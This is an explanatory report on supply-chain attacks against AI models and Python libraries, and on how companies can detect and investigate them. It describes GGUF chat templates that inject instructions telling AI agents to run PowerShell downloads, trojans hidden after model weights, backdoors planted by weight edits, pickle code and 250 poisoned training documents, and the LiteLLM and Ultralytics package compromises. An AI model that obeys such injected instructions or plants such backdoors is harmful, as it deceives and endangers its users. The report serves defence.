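Git computes a commit's identifier from a short record that includes a digest of the complete file list, the previous commit's identifier, the author and the date. In that list, a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 digest represents each weight file. Changing one weight would change the pointer, then the list, then the commit identifier, so the publisher can add a new version but can't put different files behind an old identifier. Git normally uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017. Nobody has shown how to create a different file that matches an existing file's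 SHA-1 digest, but the 2017 result is a reason to record the SHA-256 digests as well.

A pin covers only one repository. A model's configuration can refer to Python code in another repository, and Transformers has a separate option, `code_revision`, for pinning that code. An adapter refers to the base model it modifies. If it doesn't specify a commit, the base model can change while the adapter stays the same.

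Pins also delay corrections. If the publisher fixes a flawed template, the company will not receive the fix until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin to it.

### Five models among 3.27 million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the Malspark project, describes a security researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün searched for GGUF files with hidden instructions or hidden data and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of repositories with GGUF files as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

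An account called `timdedid` published three of the models, which were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction telling any AI agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to download and run a script.

An account called `Mir2k` published the other two. It had added a Windows trojan to each model file, after the weights. The trojan could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of a GGUF file that the header points to, so it ignored the trojan and the models worked normally. Days later, `Mir2k` changed the templates to make the models begin every reply with a PowerShell command. Running the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

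ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that `Mir2k` created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had names based on models that people expected other companies to release.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | `timdedid` publishes its three models |
| 22 | `Mir2k` uploads its first model, with the trojan and a clean template |
| 24 | `Mir2k` uploads its second model, also with a clean template |
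| 26 | `Mir2k` replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scans the hub |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the report and lists all five repositories as still online |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five |
| 29 | A copy of one `timdedid` model is still available from Ollama, another source of models |

Press accounts give different impressions of whether the models were still online. Faisal's headline puts downloads at 2,428 "before takedown", while ThreatRoundup, writing on 2 December, describes the models as still online on 27 November. Düzgün's own report confirms that they were online when it came out, with 2,428 downloads that day. The count had risen by 379 to 2,807 by 28 November, though some of the additional downloads were perhaps by other researchers.

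Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, although Düzgün's title calls the downloads "victims".

The count of five may also be too low. *Canary*, a self-published and undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. It counts any template that secretly changes a model's answers, including templates that suppress content. The two audits probably used different definitions and may have examined the hub at different times.

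### What a pin and a comparison would have shown

Suppose an engineer tested one of the `Mir2k` models on 25 November and pinned its commit. The template was still clean, so the model would have answered normally. Pinning would have kept out the next day's template, as would downloading the file once and continuing to use that copy. In both cases the trojan would have remained on the computer, but the model would not have output instructions to run it. A service that followed `main` would have received the new template at its next download.

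An engineer who first pinned the model on 27 November would have pinned the dangerous template. Pinning keeps a model at one version whether or not that version is safe, so the company should test a model before pinning it.

A GGUF file holds the template together with the weights, so the hub's history shows only that the file's digest has changed. To find a change in the template, the engineer has to extract it from each version and compare the two texts. For the `Mir2k` models, this would have revealed a new system message, in French, instructing the model to start every answer with a command.

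ThreatRoundup reports that, in the two changes on 26 November, the first command looked for the model file in one fixed folder, while the second searched all of the user's folders. A check of the final file would find the second command, but only the version history would show that the attacker had corrected the first, which is good evidence that the template was deliberate.

The engineer should extract the template from the downloaded file itself. Pillar Security, which demonstrated poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, warned that attackers can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

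The number of commits can be suspicious too. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a repository that stored a malicious Android app and accumulated more than 6,000 commits in less than a month, or about one every seven minutes. That rate is hard to explain as ordinary work on a model, and someone who checked only a single version would not have noticed it.

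### What neither would have caught

The trojan was in the `Mir2k` files from the first upload. Comparing the versions from 22 and 26 November would not have revealed it, because both contained it.

A check of the file's structure would have found it in either version. A GGUF file lists where each tensor (a block of weights) starts and how large it is. If the weights section starts at byte *D*, and tensor *i* starts *o*ᵢ bytes into that section and takes up *s*ᵢ bytes, the model's data ends at

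*E* = *D* + max(*o*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ).

The software never reads anything after *E*. The trojan took up 11.47 megabytes, or about 0.2% of a five-gigabyte model, so few people would notice it from the file's size. But a tool can calculate *E* from the start of the file and compare it with the file's total length, without reading the weights.

Düzgün released gguf-radar, a tool that checks both the template and the end of the file. Cornelißen had not tested it and advised people to read its code first and run it in isolation, since it had been public for only two days.

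Ordinary virus scans did not help. One of the two files contained the trojan in compressed form, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to the site's documentation, and many language models are larger.

Attackers cannot hide a program this way in a safetensors file, because the safetensors library rejects a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly. But Düzgün points out that safetensors models also come with chat templates, so the template attack would still work.

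The `timdedid` models seem to have been harmful from the start. Pinning a version would have preserved the harmful template, and there was no clean earlier version to compare it with. Comparing the three repositories with each other would have been misleading because all three contained the same file.

### When an account name changes hands

A repository's name begins with the name of the account that owns it. Unit 42's 2025 finding about deleted accounts means that if `example-lab` deleted its account, an attacker could register the name, create a new `assistant-7b` and supply files to any program that still requested `example-lab/assistant-7b`.

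Unit 42 also described a case in which a publisher moves a model to another account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so programs keep working and their owners have little reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old name and publishes a model under it, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model.

A pin protects against both attacks. The attacker's repository normally does not contain the pinned commit, so the request fails with an error. An attacker who copied the original repository could upload its whole history with the same identifiers, but the pinned service would then receive the original files.

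The commit history is poor evidence of who owns a repository, because Git lets people enter any author name and date for a commit. The repository's creation date on the hub is better evidence, because the publisher can't choose it. If the help-desk company first loaded the model in September and the hub now lists a creation date in November, the repository is not the one the company originally used. The company should record the creation date when it adopts a model.

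The company may also find that a commit in its load records no longer exists on the hub. This is a reason to investigate but not proof of a new owner, since publishers can delete old commits to save space.

Ownership records cannot reveal an attacker who uses the real publisher's account. Хакер's *Hugging Face взломали с помощью автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face advised all users to change their access tokens and check recent activity in their accounts. A publisher that checks its account activity can spot a commit it didn't make, but a customer can't easily tell that the commit came from someone else.

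### Copies whose digests no longer match

A harmful version can remain available in copies after the hub removes it. The copy on Ollama had a different name from the three `timdedid` repositories, and its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it, because Ollama's manifest listed the same SHA-256 digest that Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

This works only if the copy is exact. Many are not, because people convert models to other formats, quantise them (compress them by rounding the weights) or fine-tune them (train them further on their own data).

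| Copy | What changes | Which digests still match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under another name | Nothing | All |
| Copy with an edited template | The template | The weight files, if the template is separate; none if both are in one GGUF file |
| Conversion to another format | The arrangement of the weights | None for the weights, though a tool can sometimes compare the numbers themselves |
| Quantised copy | The weights, through rounding | None for the weights |
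| Fine-tuned model | The weights, through training | Often only the tokenizer's |
| Adapter | Nothing in the base model; it adds a small file | All of the base model's |

For most of these copies, the engineers need a record of which model each copy came from and how it was made (its lineage). Publishers on Hugging Face can name a base model in their own model's description, but this identifies the repository without specifying a commit, and nothing prevents a publisher from naming the wrong model.

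A bill of materials is a more complete record. For ordinary software, it lists every package and its version. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. CycloneDX, a widely used format for such lists, has fields for a component's digests and its ancestors. When the help-desk company makes a compressed copy of its model, the entry should contain:

- the digest of the new file
- the original repository, its full commit identifier and the digests of its files
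- the conversion tool, its version and its settings
- any adapters or training data that the company added
- the time, and the person or program that made the copy

If the entry lists only `assistant-7b` as the source of the copy, the engineers cannot tell whether it came from a good version or a bad one.

The conversion settings matter because a compressed model can behave differently from the original. Rounding turns many slightly different weights into the same value. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that an attacker can exploit this to train a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes malicious once a user compresses it to GGUF. The attack worked on three popular language models and nine types of GGUF compression. The help-desk company therefore has to test each compressed copy separately, even if it made the copy itself from files with a valid signature.

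### An investigation from one bad commit

Suppose the help-desk assistant now runs on 50 servers, which all keep the load records described earlier. On 12 October 2026, `example-lab` announces that someone stole an access token and used it to publish a bad commit, `c47a…e902`, on 28 September. The commit added the fraudulent refund instruction to `tokenizer_config.json`. By the time of the announcement, the company had tested this commit without asking any questions about refunds, moved its pin to it from `9d1c…40e7`, and begun to update its servers in groups.

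The engineers first search their load records for the bad commit and find 12 servers. Four loaded it at 09:00 on 6 October and eight at 09:00 on 9 October. They then search for the altered file's digest and find one more machine, a laptop. The laptop's record has no commit identifier because its owner had copied the model's folder from a colleague.

Some machines may have kept no record. On these, the engineers can check the folder where Hugging Face's software stores downloads, which names each version's subfolder after its commit. A subfolder named after the bad version's commit shows that the machine downloaded that version, but not that it loaded it.

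The engineers next need to find out how long each server used the altered template. A running service keeps the template in memory, so replacing the file on disk does not stop the service from using the altered version. The engineers shut down the service on all 12 servers at 09:00 on 12 October. Four servers had used the altered template for six days and eight for three, a total of 48 server-days. If each server handles 400 conversations a day, about 19,200 conversations need review. Searching for the fraudulent site's address will find most of the harmful replies, but it could miss any in which the model wrote the address differently.

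The bills of materials list two models that the company made from the bad commit. One is a compressed GGUF copy on 20 laptops in the company's shops. The earlier searches missed it because it has a new digest and its load records name a local file. The engineers can repair this copy by restoring the old template, because the attacker did not change the weights.

They also check which software the laptops use. JFrog explains that in versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72, a malicious template could run code on the computer. The altered template contained only text for the model, so even an old version would have been safe here. With a different template, laptops running an old version might have needed a full investigation.

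The second derived model is harder to repair because the company had fine-tuned it on past customer conversations formatted with the altered template. The fraudulent instruction was therefore part of the training text, and restoring the old template can't undo any effect it had on the weights. The engineers should retrain this model from a safe version.

The commit just before the bad one may not be safe, because the thief could have used the token earlier to make a less obvious change. `Mir2k` had put its trojan in place days before the template that used it. The engineers choose `9d1c…40e7`, which they tested in September, and ask `example-lab` to confirm that it predates the theft. They restore it from the company's own storage, check it against the signed manifest and restart the servers. New load records show that all 50 servers are using the old files. The engineers also block the bad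 file's digest, in case someone has a copy on a laptop.

The investigation would have been much larger if the records had been incomplete:

| Missing information | How the search widens |
|---|---|
| File digests | The copied folder on the first laptop does not appear, so the engineers have to examine every machine that might hold a copy |
| Load times | The 12 servers may have used the template since 28 September: 168 server-days, or 67,200 conversations |
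| Commit identifiers and digests | Any of the 50 servers may have used it since 28 September: 700 server-days, or 280,000 conversations |
| Commit identifiers, digests and the date of the bad commit | Any of the 50 may have used it since the first load on 2 September: 2,000 server-days, or 800,000 conversations |
| Lineage | The engineers have to extract and read the template of every GGUF file in the company, and may overlook the fine-tuned model |
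| Library versions | The engineers cannot tell from the records whether a template could have run code on the shop laptops |
| Account that ran the service | If code did run, the engineers have to replace every password on the machine, instead of only those the account could read |

The date of a bad commit can be hard to establish if the hub has deleted the repository. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates that the nullifAI models went unnoticed for more than eight months, but the estimate is based on screenshots because the repositories had been deleted. The help-desk company can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of each version it uses and the commit history up to that point.

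## How do compromised libraries get in, and what traces do they leave?

The help-desk company's signed manifest covers the model's eleven files. The service also needs PyTorch, Transformers and their dependencies. Most of these come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that Python's installer, pip, downloads packages from by default. Code in a malicious package can finish running before the service opens any of the model files.

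### When a package can run code

| Stage | When it happens | What runs | Events it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | On the machine that builds the service, perhaps days earlier | The package's set-up script, if the package comes as source code | pip starts a new process, which can open files and connections |
| Start-up | Whenever any Python program starts | Certain lines in start-up files | `open`, `compile`, `exec`, `import` |
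| Import | When a program first imports the package | The module's code, from top to bottom | `import`, `exec` |
| Later use | When the program calls one of the package's functions | That function | None for the call itself, only for files, processes or connections that it opens |

Many packages come as wheels, archives that pip only unpacks. Packages that come as source code are riskier to install because pip runs their set-up scripts. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a typosquatting package that replaced the normal install step with harmful code. A company can configure pip to accept only wheels, but a wheel can still contain files that Python will run later.

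Some of those files run when Python starts. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) explains that Python first processes the executable lines in files ending in `.pth`, then tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`. (PyTorch model files often have the same ending but are unrelated.) Start-up files normally tell Python where to find modules. If a malicious package adds one, the file's code runs in every Python program that uses the same set of packages, even if that program never uses the malicious package.

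Code that runs at import affects fewer programs. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a package for using Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM (2026), whose library gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, told its users they were safe because its code never imported `mistralai`.

Suppose the help-desk engineers start recording when their program calls `from_pretrained`. By then, the libraries have been installed on another machine, start-up code has run, and the imports are done. If a start-up file had copied the server's passwords and finished, the record would still show eleven model files read and no new processes. It could include a compromised library's code only if that code ran during later use.

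To catch start-up code, the company needs an audit hook that is in place before Python starts, or a system-call record that begins when the container starts. The build machine also needs its own record because it often holds passwords for publishing software or controlling cloud services.

### torchtriton: the same name on two sites

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds (preview versions released every day) needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch, pip gave PyPI priority, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the package from PyPI instead. Users of the stable releases were unaffected. The attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's systems.

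The false package contained a compiled program that ran when code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the computer's environment settings, the user's remote-login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them out inside encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers normally use to look up network addresses. A gateway that recorded only web traffic could have missed the theft.

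PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December but did not say who noticed it. A list of installed package names could not show which `torchtriton` a computer had, so PyTorch published the malicious program's digest and a command that looked for the program in its usual folder. The command located the `triton` package without importing it, because importing it would have run the program.

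PyTorch also told users to clear pip's cache, because pip keeps copies of packages it has downloaded and could have reinstalled the bad one. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Users could not check this, so replacing their keys was safer.

### Ultralytics: malicious releases with valid attestations

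In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a library for YOLO models. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identifies the payload as XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 was available for more than 12 hours, starting on the evening of 4 December. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker published 8.3.45, which stayed up for about eight hours, and 8.3.46.

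Mining takes a lot of processing power, which made the attack easy to notice. According to Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's report, the first warning came from Google Colab's automatic abuse detection. Colab is a service for running Python code online. Users also noticed unusually high processor use. A program that copied a few passwords and stopped would have caused neither warning.

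Investigators could trace the releases because Ultralytics used build attestations, signed statements of which repository and workflow published a package file. A workflow is a set of automated steps that builds and publishes software, in this case on GitHub. The attestations also appear in Sigstore's public log.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how attestations distinguished the two rounds of the attack. They showed that the first two malicious versions came from the project's own workflow, so the malicious code must have been in the source repository or entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with the build cache, which stores files that the workflow reuses between runs.

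The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an API token, which may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI gives an approved workflow a short-lived credential for each release, so the project no longer needed a permanent token, but nobody had revoked the old one.

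A company that refused any Ultralytics release without an attestation would have blocked the last two of the four malicious versions but installed the first two. The attestations on the first two were accurate, because the project's workflow had published them. They still helped investigators rule out a stolen upload token for those releases and focus on the source and the build. Schulz and colleagues attributed all four releases to the workflow, but the last two had no attestations, which is good evidence that they were published another way.

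PyPI expects attestations to prevent more attacks once installation tools record where a package normally comes from. A tool with a record of attestations on earlier Ultralytics releases could have warned users that version 8.3.45 had none.

### LiteLLM: a security scanner that leaked the publishing password

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library with more than 95 million downloads a month. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built its software. They present this as their current understanding.

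HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 19 March attackers moved the version tags of the Trivy scanner to malicious code. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so its build ran the altered scanner. All of LiteLLM's build steps shared one environment, which also held its permanent publishing credentials. The scanner could therefore read the PyPI credential, and the attackers used it to upload packages without going through LiteLLM's release process.

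The malicious code in LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched for passwords, remote-login keys and cloud credentials, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported a particular file. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, also had a `.pth` file, so the code ran whenever Python started.

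The attack came to light because its `.pth` file started another Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the computer crashed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, after the package crashed inside his code editor. A better-written program might have taken longer to find, but Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* goes too far in arguing that nobody would have noticed it, since security companies also examine new packages.

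FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion and the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". A user who checked the discussion might have thought the report of the attack was mistaken.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined the packages. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, so this would make the exposure longer. The sources don't settle exactly how long it lasted, but LiteLLM avoids the problem by asking anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

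Comparing the packages with the source gave the clearest evidence of tampering. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, and the malicious code was not in the repository. LiteLLM then checked 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images by computing each one's digest, searching its contents for known signs of the attack and comparing them with the corresponding Git commit. All of them passed.

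Checking the installed files only against the package's own manifest would have missed the tampering. Every wheel contains this manifest, called `RECORD`, and StepSecurity found that the attackers had added the `.pth` file to it with a correct digest.

Companies could search their build systems' logs to find out whether they had installed a bad version. LiteLLM published two user-contributed scripts that search those logs for the version numbers. Both scripts search from 08:00 to 12:44 by default, so a company that changed only the date would miss installations between 12:44 and 16:00. The scripts also treat a log they cannot retrieve as having no match, so "No matches found" might mean only that the company had deleted its logs.

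### October 2026: a signed release from the wrong repository

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing its container images. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, it also separated testing from publishing to make it harder for a compromised test tool to reach the release credentials. LiteLLM later acknowledged that this new system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

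The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's investigation. In May someone accidentally published a key to one of LiteLLM's internal systems, and the team noticed but never revoked it. The attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then tokens for two engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week, which let the attacker start a release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

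The altered workflow took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 contained no malware. The attacker had deleted the workflow's records, but the false repository name remained in the container image's build record, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A program that compares the full name with the expected one would detect the extra hyphen more reliably than a person.

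This release also used start-up files. In March LiteLLM had told users to check their version by running `pip show litellm`. In October the same command would have started the malware again, because pip is a Python program. It is safer to examine the disk from another machine, or to inspect the package folder without starting Python. LiteLLM warned that the computer might still be compromised even if the known malicious files were missing.

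TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies noticed the release within six minutes. PyPI still offered it for about an hour and three-quarters, during which it received about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may be much lower or higher, for the same reasons as with models.

### Lock files

A lock file lists every package a service needs, with the exact version and the digests of the files that pip may install. If pip is set to check these digests, it stops the installation when a file doesn't match. A lock file made before each of these attacks would have kept the malicious packages out, including the fake `torchtriton`.

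The list has to include packages that the engineers did not choose. LiteLLM warned that AI agent frameworks could install it as a dependency. The company also has to pin its build tools. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its Python packages and so was safe in March, but the unpinned scanner had already exposed the publishing credentials.

A lock file is only as safe as the versions it lists. Suppose a help-desk engineer had updated the company's lock file at 10:45 on 24 March, six minutes after LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared. The file would have listed the malicious version with its correct digest. Every machine that installed from the file would have received the malware, and every digest check would have passed. Once PyPI removed the release, new installations would have failed unless pip found a copy in its cache or in the company's own store.

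The lock file would still have helped the investigation. If the company keeps it in Git, the history shows when version 1.82.7 entered the file and when someone removed it. The engineers can then list the builds made between those two commits, even if the build logs are gone.

### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own server for approved packages. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended using one in comments to Help Net Security after an attack on Microsoft's agent-framework package in November 2026. The mirror also records which machine downloaded which file, so the company does not have to rely on each build machine's log.

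A mirror gives much less protection if pip can also use PyPI. The torchtriton attack exploited this setup. Users had PyTorch's own site as an additional source, and pip chose the package on PyPI instead. The company should make the mirror the only source and block direct connections from its build machines to PyPI.

Mirrors can also keep harmful packages in circulation. A mirror that copied new releases automatically could have stored LiteLLM 1.82.7 within minutes and kept supplying it after PyPI deleted it. When someone reports a malicious release, the company has to remove it from the mirror too.

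### Waiting before an update

Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before upgrading to new versions of the packages LiteLLM uses. The length of past attacks suggests how long the wait should be.

| Malicious package | Time available |
|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November 2026 | About 8 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | 31 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
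| elementary-data 0.23.3, April 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | 12 hours 24 minutes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About five days |

The agent-framework times come from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026) gives the figure for elementary-data, a data-monitoring tool.

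Waiting a week before installing new releases would have avoided all six. However, as with malicious models, the known cases are mostly the conspicuous ones, and a week's delay would not help against code that stayed hidden for months. The delay also helps only if someone else examines the package during that week.

The waiting period delays corrections, as pinning a model does. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can use a public security fix to work out how to attack systems that don't have it yet. It therefore plans to give customers the most urgent fixes privately before it publishes them. The help-desk company could exempt urgent fixes from its waiting period, but it should check those releases more carefully, since an attacker can describe a malicious version as a security fix.

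### Comparing a package with its source

An engineer can compare a package with its source by downloading the file from PyPI, finding the commit it is supposed to come from, and looking for differences. This works well for a package made entirely of Python files. It would have revealed the added code in both LiteLLM attacks and in the Ultralytics releases that came through the poisoned build cache.

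The engineer has to start from the right repository. The build record for LiteLLM 1.107.0 pointed to the attacker's copy, so comparing the package with that repository would have meant trusting the attacker's code. The comparison also cannot reveal harmful code in the official source. PyPI advises projects not to accept files that people can't read, and cites the backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils, where malicious code was hidden in a binary archive.

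Compiled packages are harder to check because their files do not resemble the source. PyTorch is largely compiled code, so to check it the help-desk engineers would have to build it themselves with the same tools and settings, and the result might still differ for harmless reasons. They would probably have to rely on PyTorch's developers instead.

The company could instead compare each new version with the one it already uses, and hold the update until someone has explained any new `.pth` file, new `sitecustomize.py` or compiled file in a package that had none before. This rule would have flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8, LiteLLM 1.107.0 and the two agent-framework releases. It would have missed LiteLLM 1.82.7, because the attackers added their code to an existing Python file, and finding it required reading the new lines.

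## Can these methods reveal a model whose behaviour was altered?

Suppose an attacker retrains the help-desk model's weights but doesn't change its chat template. The retrained model sends customers to a fraudulent site whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase that activates it a trigger. The attacker saves the new weights in four safetensors files with the same names, sizes and layout as the originals.

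When the service restarts with altered weights, it opens the same files, reads the same number of bytes and copies the numbers to the same places in memory. The loading function can check that each block of weights has the right shape, but not that the numbers are correct. A scanner finds no harmful code because the files contain none. The system calls don't change either, and MOAT excludes attacks on a model's answers from its method's scope.

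Swapping a model's files changes their digests, so a company that recorded the digests of the good files will notice the swap at once. But if the publisher's first release already contained the backdoor, there is no digest of a clean version to compare against, and the engineers have to look for evidence in the model itself.

### One false fact in GPT-J

In 2023 the company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to show how little else such a change affects. As Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT*, the altered model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon.

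They used Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a chosen fact without retraining the model. It replaces a table of weights *W* with *W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers picked to change the output for the chosen subject and as little as possible for everything else.

Mithril Security uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name `EleuterAI`, without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but there was no mention that the model spread a falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done.

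The accuracy of the original and the altered model differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that tests can hardly detect such edits. Their result is limited evidence for this, because nobody would expect a test of toxic language to reveal an error about the moon landing. A single question about Apollo 11 would have revealed it. Such edits are difficult to detect because an attacker can pick any fact, and no benchmark covers them all.

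Comparing this copy's digest with that of EleutherAI's public original would have shown that the copy had been changed. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones would also have shown where the edit was, because the difference is zero everywhere else. Subtraction is much less useful for a fine-tuned model, because ordinary training may have changed nearly every weight a little.

Engineers who lack an original can't make one by repeating the training, which usually costs too much and rarely gives exactly the same weights.

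### Code that changes the model while it loads

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) introduced Sleepy Pickle, an attack that adds code to a pickle file containing a working model. When someone loads the file, the code alters the model in memory before the program receives it. The code can change the weights or replace the functions that handle the model's input and output. Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* reports that in one demonstration the altered model told people with flu to drink bleach.

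GBHackers' *Sleepy Pickle Exploit Let Attackers Exploit ML Models And Attack End-Users* claims that the attack leaves no traces on disk. This is true of the altered model, which exists only in memory, but the pickle containing the harmful code is a file on disk, and its digest differs from that of the clean version.

| Check | Edited weights (PoisonGPT) | Sleepy Pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the file, compared with a trusted original | Differs | Differs |
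| Scan for harmful code | Nothing to find | Can find the functions that the pickle names |
| Python audit hook | Nothing unusual | Can record the functions that the pickle looks up |
| System calls during loading | Normal | May be normal |
| Comparison of the stored weights with the original's | Shows the edit | May show no difference |
| Use of safetensors only | No protection | Prevents the attack |

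The researchers told Dark Reading that sandboxes and firewalls can prevent severe damage to the user's computer. These measures don't protect the people who ask the model for advice, because the code can alter the answers without contacting another server or writing a file. After loading the model, engineers could compare a digest of the weights in memory with a digest of the stored weights. This would reveal changed weights but not a replaced function.

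### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to the model file, by adding documents to the huge collections of web text that developers use for training. The developer may then sign and release the model without knowing about the backdoor.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

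Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, by more than 50.

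The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

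The study does not show that 250 web pages are enough to control a commercial chatbot, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model had 13 billion weights. It also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

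### How often would a random test hit the trigger?

Suppose the help-desk model has a backdoor that responds only to five particular tokens in a fixed order. Its vocabulary has 152,064 entries, so the chance that five random tokens match the trigger is 1 in 152,064⁵, or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁵. A random prompt of 100 tokens has 96 places where the trigger could begin, so the chance that it contains the trigger is about 1 in 8.5 × 10²³. At 1,000 prompts a second, the engineers would need about 27 trillion years on average to hit the trigger.

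Real messages are a better test if the trigger is an ordinary phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 customer conversations. If the engineers replay *n* = 10,000 past conversations, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, or about 9.5%. The company handles 20,000 conversations a day, so a customer would use the phrase about once every five days. The model could easily pass the test and still harm a customer in its first week.

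An attacker who plans to enter the trigger personally can choose a nonsense string that no customer would type, so replaying past conversations would never find it.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

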